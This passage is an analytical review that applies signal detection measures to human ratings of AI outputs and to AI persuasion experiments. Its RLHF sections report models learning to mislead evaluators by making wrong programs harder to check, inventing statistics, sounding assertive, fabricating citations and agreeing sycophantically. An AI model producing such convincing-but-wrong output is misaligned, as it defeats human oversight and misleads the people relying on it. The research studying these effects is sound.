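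The study is too small to rank the explanations by d′. With fewer than 100 judgments of right answers and fewer than 100 of wrong ones in each group, the difference of 0.38 between the full trace and the answer alone has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.9. The evidence for the shifts in c is only slightly stronger. The traces may have been informative as well as persuasive, or the apparent gain in d′ may be due to chance.

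### A changed standard or changed evidence

If an argument makes right and wrong answers look more convincing by the same amount, c falls even though every rater keeps the same standard. The lower c for one-sided arguments therefore doesn't by itself show that the arguments biased raters into being less strict.

The algebra shows why. Let m be the average evidence from wrong answers, so that right answers average m + d′, and let k be the rater's criterion on the same scale. Then z(H) = m + d′ − k and z(F) = m − k, which gives

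**c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2 = (k − m) − d′/2**

The predicted data depend only on the difference between k and m. Lowering the criterion by 0.4 has the same effect on H, F and c as raising all the evidence by 0.4, and neither changes d′. Collecting more judgments of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations, because they predict identical data.

*Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. Simulated observers called lines of 5 and 7 cm "short" or "long", always using 6 cm as the criterion. The tails changed only how long the lines looked, but the effect appeared in c, the measure of response bias, and not in d′.

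Suppose outward tails make every line look 0.8 cm longer and perceived length has a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, as in the simulation. The observer then calls 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". An observer unaffected by the tails who lowered the criterion to 5.2 cm would give the same percentages. Someone who took c as a measure of strategy would therefore conclude that the tails had changed the observer's decision rule, even though the Müller-Lyer illusion is a standard example of an effect on perception.

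Witt and colleagues limit their argument to cases where both curves move. They write that if only the signal curve moves, d′ captures the effect on perception and c reflects decisions alone. The claim about c isn't quite right, because a gain in d′ lowers c even if the criterion doesn't move, as happened with the trained super-recognisers.

Being impressed by length is a rater's mistake whichever way it works, so it seems fair to call both versions rater bias, but they need different remedies. Raters with a lax standard can be stricter. But if long explanations look more convincing, stricter raters will reject more answers of every length, and long explanations will keep their advantage. It would then be better to trim the explanations to equal length.

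### Mixing styles within each rater

Although c alone can't show which explanation is right, a study's design can make one more likely. Psychologists faced the same problem in research on false memories. People who study words such as "thread", "pin" and "eye" often wrongly remember seeing "needle". Michael Miller and George Wolford found a stronger bias towards answering "old" for words like "needle" and concluded that people lower their criterion for such words.

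Wixted and Stretch (2000), in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory*, replied that a fixed criterion would give the same results if the related words made "needle" feel more familiar. They also pointed out that Miller and Wolford's test mixed different types of word, so the criterion-shift account would require people to move their criterion more than 40 times in 72 items.

People seem reluctant to change their criterion from one item to the next. In an earlier experiment by Stretch and Wixted, participants studied red words five times and blue words once. They could sensibly have demanded a stronger memory before calling a red word "old". The new red and blue words in the test differed only in colour, so a change of criterion would have produced different false-alarm rates. These rates were almost equal, at 20% for red and 18% for blue, although participants recognised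 82% of the old red words and only 58% of the old blue ones. Yet the criterion measure c was −0.03 for red words and 0.36 for blue ones, which could easily be mistaken for a change in strategy. When strong and weak words came in separate lists, people did adjust their criterion.

*Criterion shifts change the pattern of output interference* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Setting the share of old items at 20%, 50% or 80% shifted people's criteria when each group saw only one share, but not when the same people saw all three.

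Steyvers and colleagues mixed all nine styles within each participant's 40 questions. If the styles came in random order, the length changed about 26 times. Participants were not told to treat long and short explanations differently. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* similarly treats interleaved conditions with no reward for switching criteria as a way to separate biased perception from biased decisions. It is therefore more likely that long explanations looked more convincing than that people relaxed their standard each time they saw one.

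This argument has exceptions. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) say in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* that people can change their criterion within a list if they get feedback or explicit instructions, or if two kinds of item differ very noticeably. Jou, Escamilla and colleagues (2020) go further in *Why are the Trial-By-Trial, Strength-Based Criterion Shifts Hard to Observe?* and blame earlier failures to find such shifts on cues that made no sense to participants. Nobody in ordinary life judges a red word more strictly than a blue one, whereas teachers who grade essays and farmers who sort eggs apply several standards in quick succession without trouble.

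The phrase "I am not sure" is more meaningful than the length of an explanation, which is more meaningful than the colour of a word. A participant could easily have adopted a rule such as never going above 50% when the explanation included that phrase. Mixing styles therefore supports the changed-evidence reading better for length than for stated confidence.

### What anchor items add

Separate groups or batches with only one style each lose this advantage, because raters can settle into a different standard for each. Including the same anchor items (answers with known labels and unchanged explanations) in every batch helps. In the following made-up example, raters judge a batch of short explanations and then a batch of long ones, with the same anchors in both.

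| | Short explanations | Long explanations, if the evidence changed | Long explanations, if the standard changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 82% | 82% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| d′ | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| c | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| Anchors accepted | 55% | 55% | 70% |

Only the anchors show whether long explanations simply look more convincing or raters have become more lenient. The acceptance rate for anchors rises if raters have become more lenient and otherwise stays the same.

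The human recordings in Lavan and colleagues' voice experiment worked as anchors in this way, and revealed a large change that c had hidden.

Anchors can also mislead. An average explanation may look worse among polished ones, so a change in how raters judge the anchors could come from that contrast. A rater who is lenient only towards long explanations will judge a short anchor the same way in every batch, so their leniency would look like a change in the evidence.

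Researchers can also check for bias by reversing the question. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, changed which response went with which perception in a simple visual task. With AI answers, researchers could ask half of the raters whether each answer is right and the other half whether it is wrong. Raters who prefer saying "yes" would accept more answers under the first question and reject more under the second. Raters who find the explanations convincing would accept the same answers under both questions, but so would raters with a lenient standard. This check can therefore rule out only a preference for "yes".

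## Approving wrong answers after training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings of a model's outputs to train that model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward therefore depends on whether an output looks right to a rater. Correct answers usually look right, but so do wrong answers whose mistakes raters miss.

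In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training models on human feedback affects human evaluators' judgments. Their models had about 7 billion parameters, small even for 2024, so the percentages they report are a poor guide to current chatbots. The experiment is more useful for showing how training can change what raters approve.

Here correct outputs are the signal and approval is a "yes" response, so F is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve, and a negative c means they lean towards approval.

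### Reading questions and programs

The first task came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had access to the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The second task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The reference label was "correct" only if the program passed all of the benchmark's tests, an average of 34.

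For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained a task-specific reward model on people's ratings of answers and arguments, and a general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

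For each of 250 questions per task, evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model had produced them. No evaluator saw the same question twice. Evaluators rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

| | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts (E) | Wrong outputs approved (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
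| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Wen and colleagues found that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' extra mistakes, because they spent slightly longer on each program after the models' training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

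### Why the false-alarm rate isn't enough

The last column looks like proof that evaluators got worse at telling right from wrong, but it leaves out how often they approved correct outputs. Suppose they had approved 80% of the correct programs before training:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 29.6% | 1.38 | −0.15 |
| After, if H stays the same | 80% | 47.9% | 0.89 | −0.39 |
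| After, if d′ stays the same | 91% | 47.9% | 1.38 | −0.64 |

If H stayed at 80%, evaluators lost about a third of their ability to discriminate. If H rose to 91%, they discriminated as well as before but approved more programs, both correct and incorrect, either because they had become more lenient or because all the programs looked more convincing.

The rise in wrong verdicts, which Wen and colleagues also cite as evidence that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, is ambiguous too. When most programs are wrong, approving more of them produces more mistakes even if d′ hasn't changed. In the constant-d′ example, if 35% of the programs are correct, the share of wrong verdicts rises from 26% to 34%.

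### Recovering both rates

Three published figures together are enough to find H and F. Let A be the share of outputs that evaluators approve, E the share of verdicts that are wrong and p the share of outputs that are correct. Approvals consist of hits and false alarms, while wrong verdicts consist of misses and false alarms:

**A = pH + (1 − p)F**

**E = p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F**

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A − E = 2pH − p. Adding them gives A + E = p + 2(1 − p)F. Therefore

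**H = (A − E + p) / (2p)**

**F = (A + E − p) / (2(1 − p))**

For example, 60% approval, 30% wrong verdicts and 50% correctness give H = 80% and F = 40%.

All three figures have to describe the same outputs. Wen and colleagues' A, E and p cover all 250 questions, weighted to reflect the models' typical performance. Their published F covers only the questions that both models got wrong, about 100 per task. That restriction makes the before-and-after comparison fair, but it also means the published F is not the same quantity as the F in the formulas.

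The paper's text gives only the change in approval, but if correctness stays the same, H changes by the change in A minus the change in E, divided by 2p. For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so H hardly moved, whatever the value of p. Nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs, so evaluators really did discriminate less well. A small rise in correctness wouldn't change this conclusion.

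Estimating d′ takes two more assumptions. The first is the starting models' correctness, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, put at about 35% for programs and 52% for reading after examining the experiment's code. The second is that the published F before training holds for all wrong outputs, not just those that both models got wrong. The starting H can then be calculated from E, and the rates after training from the published changes. For programs and the task-specific reward, the estimates below also assume that correctness didn't change.

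| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 66% → 65% | 30% → 52% | 0.94 → 0.35 | 0.07 → −0.22 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 55% → 46% | 41% → 64% | 0.36 → −0.44 | 0.05 → −0.12 |
| Reading, general reward | 65% → 67% | 47% → 64% | 0.46 → 0.09 | −0.15 → −0.40 |

Discrimination fell in all three cases. For programs, any assumed correctness rate from 25% to 50% gives a d′ of 0.9 to 1.0 before training and 0.2 to 0.4 after, so the result doesn't depend much on that assumption. The criterion c also fell, but evaluators may not have changed their standard for programs. If only the wrong programs came to look better, the shift in the neutral point explains the whole drop of 0.29, as it did for the trained super-recognisers.

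Each d′ is uncertain by at least ±0.3, so the drop for the general reward could be due to chance. The other two drops are larger than sampling error alone would usually produce. Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rates before and after training and found that they rose significantly in all three cases, though the result for programs, which had ten evaluators, was only just significant (p = 0.049).

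With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the outputs, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing. They approved more of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 evaluators and dismissed those who did badly in training, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model, so the evaluators were not especially gullible.

### What approval pays for

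The formula for A also shows why training on approval can have this effect. It can be rewritten as

**A = F + p(H − F)**

Raising correctness by one point therefore raises approval by H − F points, and raising F by one point raises approval by 1 − p points. Before training, H − F was about 0.36 for programs and 1 − p was 0.65, so a model rewarded directly by these evaluators would have gained almost twice as much from a one-point rise in F as from a one-point rise in correctness. It may also be easier for a small model to hide a mistake than to solve a hard problem.

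This incentive grows as training goes on. After training, H − F for programs had dropped to about 0.14, so an extra point of correctness would have raised approval by less than half as much as before. For reading with the task-specific reward, H − F was negative, so a more accurate model would have lost approval. The actual reward came from reward models and simple tests, so these numbers describe the incentive that the evaluators would have created.

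The changes in the programs fit this account. Before training, a wrong program typically failed an evaluator's first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but it was neatly divided into functions, and evaluators could easily find the mistake. Training also made wrong programs harder to read and less likely to contain the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

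Arguments for wrong answers changed in a similar way. Both models invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to notice. Training removed many of these warning signs without correcting the mistakes.

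*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape models' behaviour, interprets the experiment as a sudden jump to a persuasive style that is optimal for a flawed reward. The style may well be optimal for that reward, but the human data can't show whether the change was sudden, because evaluators judged outputs only from before and after training.

### Using the confidence ratings

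The evaluators' five confidence levels could provide a better test than a single H and F, because they give four points on an ROC curve for outputs from before training and four for outputs from after it. If evaluators had only become more generous, all eight points would lie close to the same curve. If they had become worse at discriminating, the points from after training would lie on a lower curve.

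This would also reduce the influence of the cut-off. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" (50%) as a rejection, so an argument that moved an evaluator from "unsure" to 75% turned a rejection into an approval, while one that moved them from 0% to "unsure" didn't change the results.

Wen and colleagues published a breakdown of confidence only for wrong outputs, so their data give F at each cut-off but not H. After training, evaluators more often approved wrong arguments with 100% confidence, while the increase in approvals of wrong programs was mainly at 75% confidence.

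The payments may have distorted the ratings of programs. An evaluator who was 100% confident earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong. At 75%, the payments were $4 and $2, and "unsure" paid $2 regardless. Someone with a 60% chance of being right would expect $5.80 from claiming full confidence, $3.20 from claiming 75% and $2 from admitting doubt. Claiming full confidence always has the highest expected payment, even for someone who is guessing. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. That warning alone doesn't rule out an ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the ratings. The many ratings of 75% suggest that not every evaluator chose the rating with the highest expected payment. If they all had, the five levels would have shrunk to two and the curve to a single point.

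### Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard form of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues dispute this, especially for the reading task. They found that the reward models had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they couldn't check whether an answer was right. The code also cut each passage to its first 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to settle the question. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, but could still earn more reward by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

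Chandna and colleagues then trained a model with the general reward and complete passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Correctness rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. So the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference, but the experiment didn't separate their effects.

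The human evaluation was not repeated for the corrected version, so its F is unknown. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the reward models to be flawed, to imitate raters who can't check a long passage in a short time. They also noted that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people. The first point is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can at least look up a quotation, while the reward model had nothing to look it up in. The paper also didn't mention the shortened passages.

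Chandna and colleagues therefore seem right that the reading results come from an unusual setup, in which the reward was almost unrelated to correctness. But the evaluators had the full passage and still approved many more wrong answers after training, so their loss of discrimination is a real finding about how people judge such outputs. The criticism also applies less to the results for programs. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

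A control experiment also links the effect to the flawed reward. Wen and colleagues trained models by rewarding only outputs that were correct according to the reference labels, and had people judge the results for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and F rose much less than it had with the original rewards.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Training could also reward models for sounding confident, because raters trust a confident tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then marked which responses contained factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. The results below exclude refusals.

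| Instruction to the model | Responses with errors, crowdworkers | Responses with errors, researchers | Lowest possible F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The crowdworkers found fewer errors in assertive responses, while the researchers found more. The last column is based on the assumptions that the researchers' rate is the true one and that every response the crowdworkers marked as wrong really was wrong. Even then, the crowdworkers missed 91% of the wrong assertive responses, catching only 2.2 of every 24.6.

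These figures show that crowdworkers missed most errors in assertive responses, but not why. They include approval and correctness rates but not the share of wrong verdicts, so the formulas for H and F don't apply. Assertive wording may have made wrong responses harder to distinguish from correct ones, or made crowdworkers less willing to mark errors in any response. Hosking and colleagues could settle this by matching the two sets of verdicts for each response.

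The researchers' own rates are also imprecise, because they checked only about 60 responses per style. The study combined several crowdworkers' verdicts by taking the most common one, so if only one worker in four noticed an error, the combined verdict was that the response had no error.

Factual errors lowered overall quality ratings, which developers often use for training, much less than refusals did. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response seemed. Training a model to raise these ratings could therefore make it more assertive without making it more accurate. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this: Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of perceived quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so Wen and colleagues' comparison of the same model before and after training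 is better evidence of RLHF's effects.

### Invented citations and agreement with users

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for the same incentive in invented citations, putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open-weight models at different stages of training. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% in base models, which were trained only to predict text, and 56.7% in models with further training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the models with further training but not in the three original base models.

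Naboulsi also built an automatic judge that considered only surface features of the citations and never checked whether they existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A human rater who counts citations without looking them up would have the same weakness, but the study had no human raters. The study also didn't vary the reward, and Naboulsi concludes that the models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. One of the study's registered predictions was that training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and it failed.

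Approval can also reward a model for agreeing with its user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this mathematically and defines sycophancy as the chance that a model agrees with a false belief implied by the prompt. If we treat true beliefs as the signal and agreement as a "yes", this is the model's false-alarm rate. It has the same limitation as the evaluators' F, because a model could lower it by disagreeing with everyone.

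In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such agreement without fixing the flawed reward. They trained a small model to say whether a user's answers to one-digit addition problems were correct, and rewarded it for agreeing even when the user was wrong. In one version, each training prompt also stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When they later told this model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, it wrongly agreed on 21.6% of problems, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such statements. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

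The 47.9% seems to be a share of all the problems, since it and the accuracy add up to almost 100%. If about half of the users' answers were wrong, the ordinary model agreed with nearly every answer (H was about 99% and F about 96%). The new method would then have lowered F to about 43% but H only to about 91%, so the model became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones rather than just disagreeing more. However, these figures are averages over nine training runs, and the method worked in only six.

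## Taking advice from a persuasive AI that may be wrong

Training that makes wrong answers more convincing could also make a chatbot's bad advice harder to resist. But if people follow one chatbot more often than another, they may be taking more good advice, more bad advice or both. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities if we treat true advice as the signal and following any advice as a "yes". Persuading someone of a true claim is then a hit, and persuading them of a false claim is a false alarm. Psychologists call it a truth advantage when true claims persuade more often than false ones, and d′ measures its size. A negative c means people lean towards following advice, whether true or false.

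*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to ten datasets in which an AI advised people on decisions such as diagnosing skin cancer. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted 34% of its correct advice and 20% of its incorrect advice, so d′ was 0.43 and c was 0.63. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so the best criterion was about −1.1. People were therefore too hard to persuade, and a more persuasive adviser would have made them more accurate.

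### Five conversations with an adviser

The advice in those datasets was mostly a bare verdict or a probability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied advisers that could argue. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car (the balloon moves forwards). The questions were deliberately counterintuitive, and participants in the first two experiments got about half of them right.

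Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for and allowed AI advisers to lie. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

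| Experiment | People taking advice | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Final advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | True for about half, on a question they were unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | No | As in experiment 1 |
| 3 | 420 students | About half of them | Always false, on a question they had confidently got right |
| 4 | 263 US adults | Yes | True for about half, on a question they were confident about |

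The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. Half of the students in experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer. In experiment 4 the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

The best-known numbers come from the conversations in experiment 3. With feedback, 67% of participants followed the final advice of an AI that had always been right, and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. The 95% confidence interval for this 46-point difference is about 29 to 63 points. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

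All four figures are false-alarm rates, because the final advice in experiment 3 was always false. On their own, they can't show whether feedback made people more discerning. Participants had first answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and a good record made the AI more likely to persuade them to change that answer.

### What feedback changed

Experiment 1 can show this because its final advice was true for about half of the participants in each group. The published percentages and sample sizes are enough to calculate H and F for each kind of record, although the last row is approximate because of rounding.

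| Adviser's record | True advice followed (H) | False advice followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 94% | 96% | −0.2 | −1.6 |
| Right half of the time | 87% | 71% | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Always wrong | about 45% | about 75% | about −0.8 | about −0.3 |

The adviser's record clearly changed c. Its effect on d′ is less certain, since each row is based on about 40 people and each d′ has a margin of error of 0.9 or more. Participants learned from feedback how far to trust the adviser, but there is no sign that it helped them judge the next argument. Even the adviser that had been wrong all four times persuaded 61% of people. They rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so a questionnaire about trust would have badly underestimated its influence. However, many of them might have switched anyway, since they were unsure of their original answers. Jones and colleagues estimate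 the chance of a spontaneous switch at about 40%.

In experiment 2, which had no feedback, the three kinds of adviser persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% of participants. Without feedback, people have to tell good advice from bad by judging the advice itself, which takes the same ability that d′ measures. If false arguments sound as good as true ones, people can't distinguish four wrong answers in a row from four right ones.

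The design also kept participants from judging an adviser by how often it disputed their confident answers. The first four questions were two that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong, so an adviser that was always right and one that was always wrong each disputed two of the four answers. Normally, people's confident answers are more often right, and a bad adviser could be recognised because it disputed too many of them. Here, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Jones and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which people did learn an adviser's quality without feedback, so the conclusion that people need feedback may hold mainly for questions as misleading as these.

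Participants without feedback resisted some of the false advice. In the first four conversations of experiment 3, when the adviser disagreed with them, they followed 81% of its true advice and 48% of its false advice. But those who had resisted an unhelpful adviser trusted it no less in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

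Asking the chatbot itself for more evidence is a poor substitute for feedback. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence to help them. Only 5.9% of those with an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random examples of it. People with the ordinary chatbot still became more confident, because a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's guess makes the guess look better without testing it.

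Experiment 3 suggests that trust in AI can be gained as well as lost, although Jones and colleagues conclude that it starts high and is lost rather than gained. Compared with no feedback, feedback lowered the false-alarm rate for the unhelpful AI from 48% to 21% and raised the rate for the helpful AI from 38% to 67%. Both shifts are about 0.75 in z-scores.

Participants had good reason to trust the helpful AI more, given its record. Someone with a d′ of 0.5 who expects an adviser to be right 80% of the time should have a c of about −2.8, which means following almost all of its advice. The participants mistakenly expected the fifth piece of advice to resemble the first four, but the experimenters had deliberately made it different.

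### Why confidence mattered

Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations, when the adviser had no record yet, with the final conversations of experiments 1, 2 and 4 to measure the truth advantage separately from the adviser's record. In 677 conversations where an AI disagreed with the participant, people followed 81% of true advice and 71% of false advice. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling true advice from false (d′ = 0.32, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 0.5), and they had a strong bias towards following the AI (c = −0.72).

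This small advantage came almost entirely from people who had been confident in their original answer. The rates below are predictions from the researchers' statistical model.

| Confidence in original answer | True advice followed (H) | False advice followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 60% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

As people became more confident, they became much harder to persuade if they were right, but their resistance changed little if they were wrong. Confidence therefore did more than make people stubborn, which would have raised c and left d′ the same. The likely reason is that someone who is right often knows something that conflicts with a false argument, such as a fact or a worked example. Someone who is unsure has little to check an argument against, so true and false arguments look about equally good.

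The results for one-line hints support this explanation. In the first four rounds, participants without feedback followed 25% of true hints and 32% of false ones, so they didn't favor true hints when there was no argument to examine. If the true answers had simply been more plausible, participants should have followed the true hints more often.

Part of the advantage may come from the AI rather than the listener. The AI advisers gave up their position in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a falsehood, but in only 1 of the 1,467 where they had to defend the truth. When the 12 pooled conversations in which the AI gave up are excluded, the rates are 81% and 73%, a difference that is no longer quite significant (p = 0.053). The true answer was also usually the one the AI would have given if it had not been assigned a side, and models may argue better for what they would have said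 anyway. If so, a model that is itself mistaken might be better at persuading people of the falsehood.

### AI advisers and human advisers

Across experiment 4, participants ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human ones 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the participant's original answer. The final conversations, where the adviser always disagreed, give a clearer comparison:

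| Adviser | True advice followed (H) | False advice followed (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 63% | 0.44 | −0.55 |
| Human | 65% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.03 |

The AI was more persuasive than humans mostly because it shifted people's criterion, making them more willing to accept an answer whether it was true or false. It persuaded more people of true answers than humans did, and almost twice as many of false ones. People also seemed worse at telling true answers from false ones when the AI was persuading them, but the 95% confidence intervals for d′ are wide (about 0 to 0.9 for the AI and 0.4 to 1.3 for humans), and the difference in d′ was not significant.

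Trust in AI as such probably doesn't explain this result, although Jones and colleagues describe it as greater trust in AI advisers. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those with a human adviser, 53% thought it was an AI, and they were about as easy to persuade as the rest (51% against 47%). The AI seems to have argued better. Its messages were about four times as long, and length alone can make an explanation more convincing. When defending the truth, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. As with long explanations, the lower c doesn't show that people relaxed their standard.

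### Truth advantages in other studies

True advice seems to have had a far larger advantage over false advice in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz with two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for changing people's minds. People gave Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was true and 45.7% of the time when it was false.

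Most of that gap comes from what people already knew. Those who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time, so someone who ignored the adviser would still match its answer 70.2% of the time when that answer was true and 29.8% of the time when it was false. The next table uses the published accuracies to put all three groups on the same scale.

| | Adviser's answer given when true (H) | Adviser's answer given when false (F) | d′ | c |
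|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0 |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 1.09 | −0.23 |
| Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.06 | −0.40 |

Persuasion changed response bias (c) but not discrimination (d′). The published rates of agreement with true advice are higher than these accuracies, though the two should match in a two-option quiz. Using the published rates gives a d′ of 1.31 for Claude and 1.42 for humans, so Claude's advantage is still in c. Jones's experiments found a much smaller truth advantage, partly because they looked at cases where the participant disagreed with the adviser, so the participant's own answer did not support the advice even when it was true.

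Liu and colleagues also found that people followed Claude less as the quiz went on. The rate fell by 1.6 percentage points per question for false advice and by 0.4 for true advice, though the decline for true advice wasn't significant. From the first question to the tenth, the fitted trends imply that c rose from about −0.7 to −0.4, while d′ rose only from about 1.25 to 1.4. This suggests that people became more reluctant to follow any advice, but only slightly better at telling true advice from false. The rate for true advice fell less partly because H was already close to its ceiling, where the same change in criterion moves a percentage less.

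The average truth advantage disappeared again with conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed such a theory with an AI that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the second of four experiments, an ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against.

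The largest shifts differed in a way these averages don't show. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory and 7% when it argued for it. If only shifts that large count as persuasion, d′ is about 0.5. A truth advantage can therefore depend on how large a shift the researcher counts as persuasion.

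An earlier study, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), suggests that an opponent can supply the knowledge that an unsure listener lacks. Judges became more accurate when two AI debaters on opposite sides became more persuasive. When a single AI argued unopposed, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate, because it helped the AI more when its answer was wrong. Jones's participants also heard from a single AI with no opponent.

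Jones's participants also earned nothing extra for right answers, so they may have had little reason to think hard, but higher stakes may not help much. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice raised people's confidence by 46 points out of 100 and lowered the share of questions they got right by 18 points. Higher stakes reduced the gain in confidence by about 11 points but had no measurable effect on the loss of accuracy.

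### From "more persuasive" to "more misleading"

Whether a persuasive adviser leaves people worse off depends on how often it is right. In Liu's quiz, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when its advice was true and lowered it by 15.1 when it was false. If p is the share of advice that is true, then

**change in accuracy = 12.2p − 15.1(1 − p)**

For human persuaders, the gain and the loss were both 7.8 points.

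| Share of advice that is true | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −6.9 | −3.1 |
| 50% | −1.5 | 0 |
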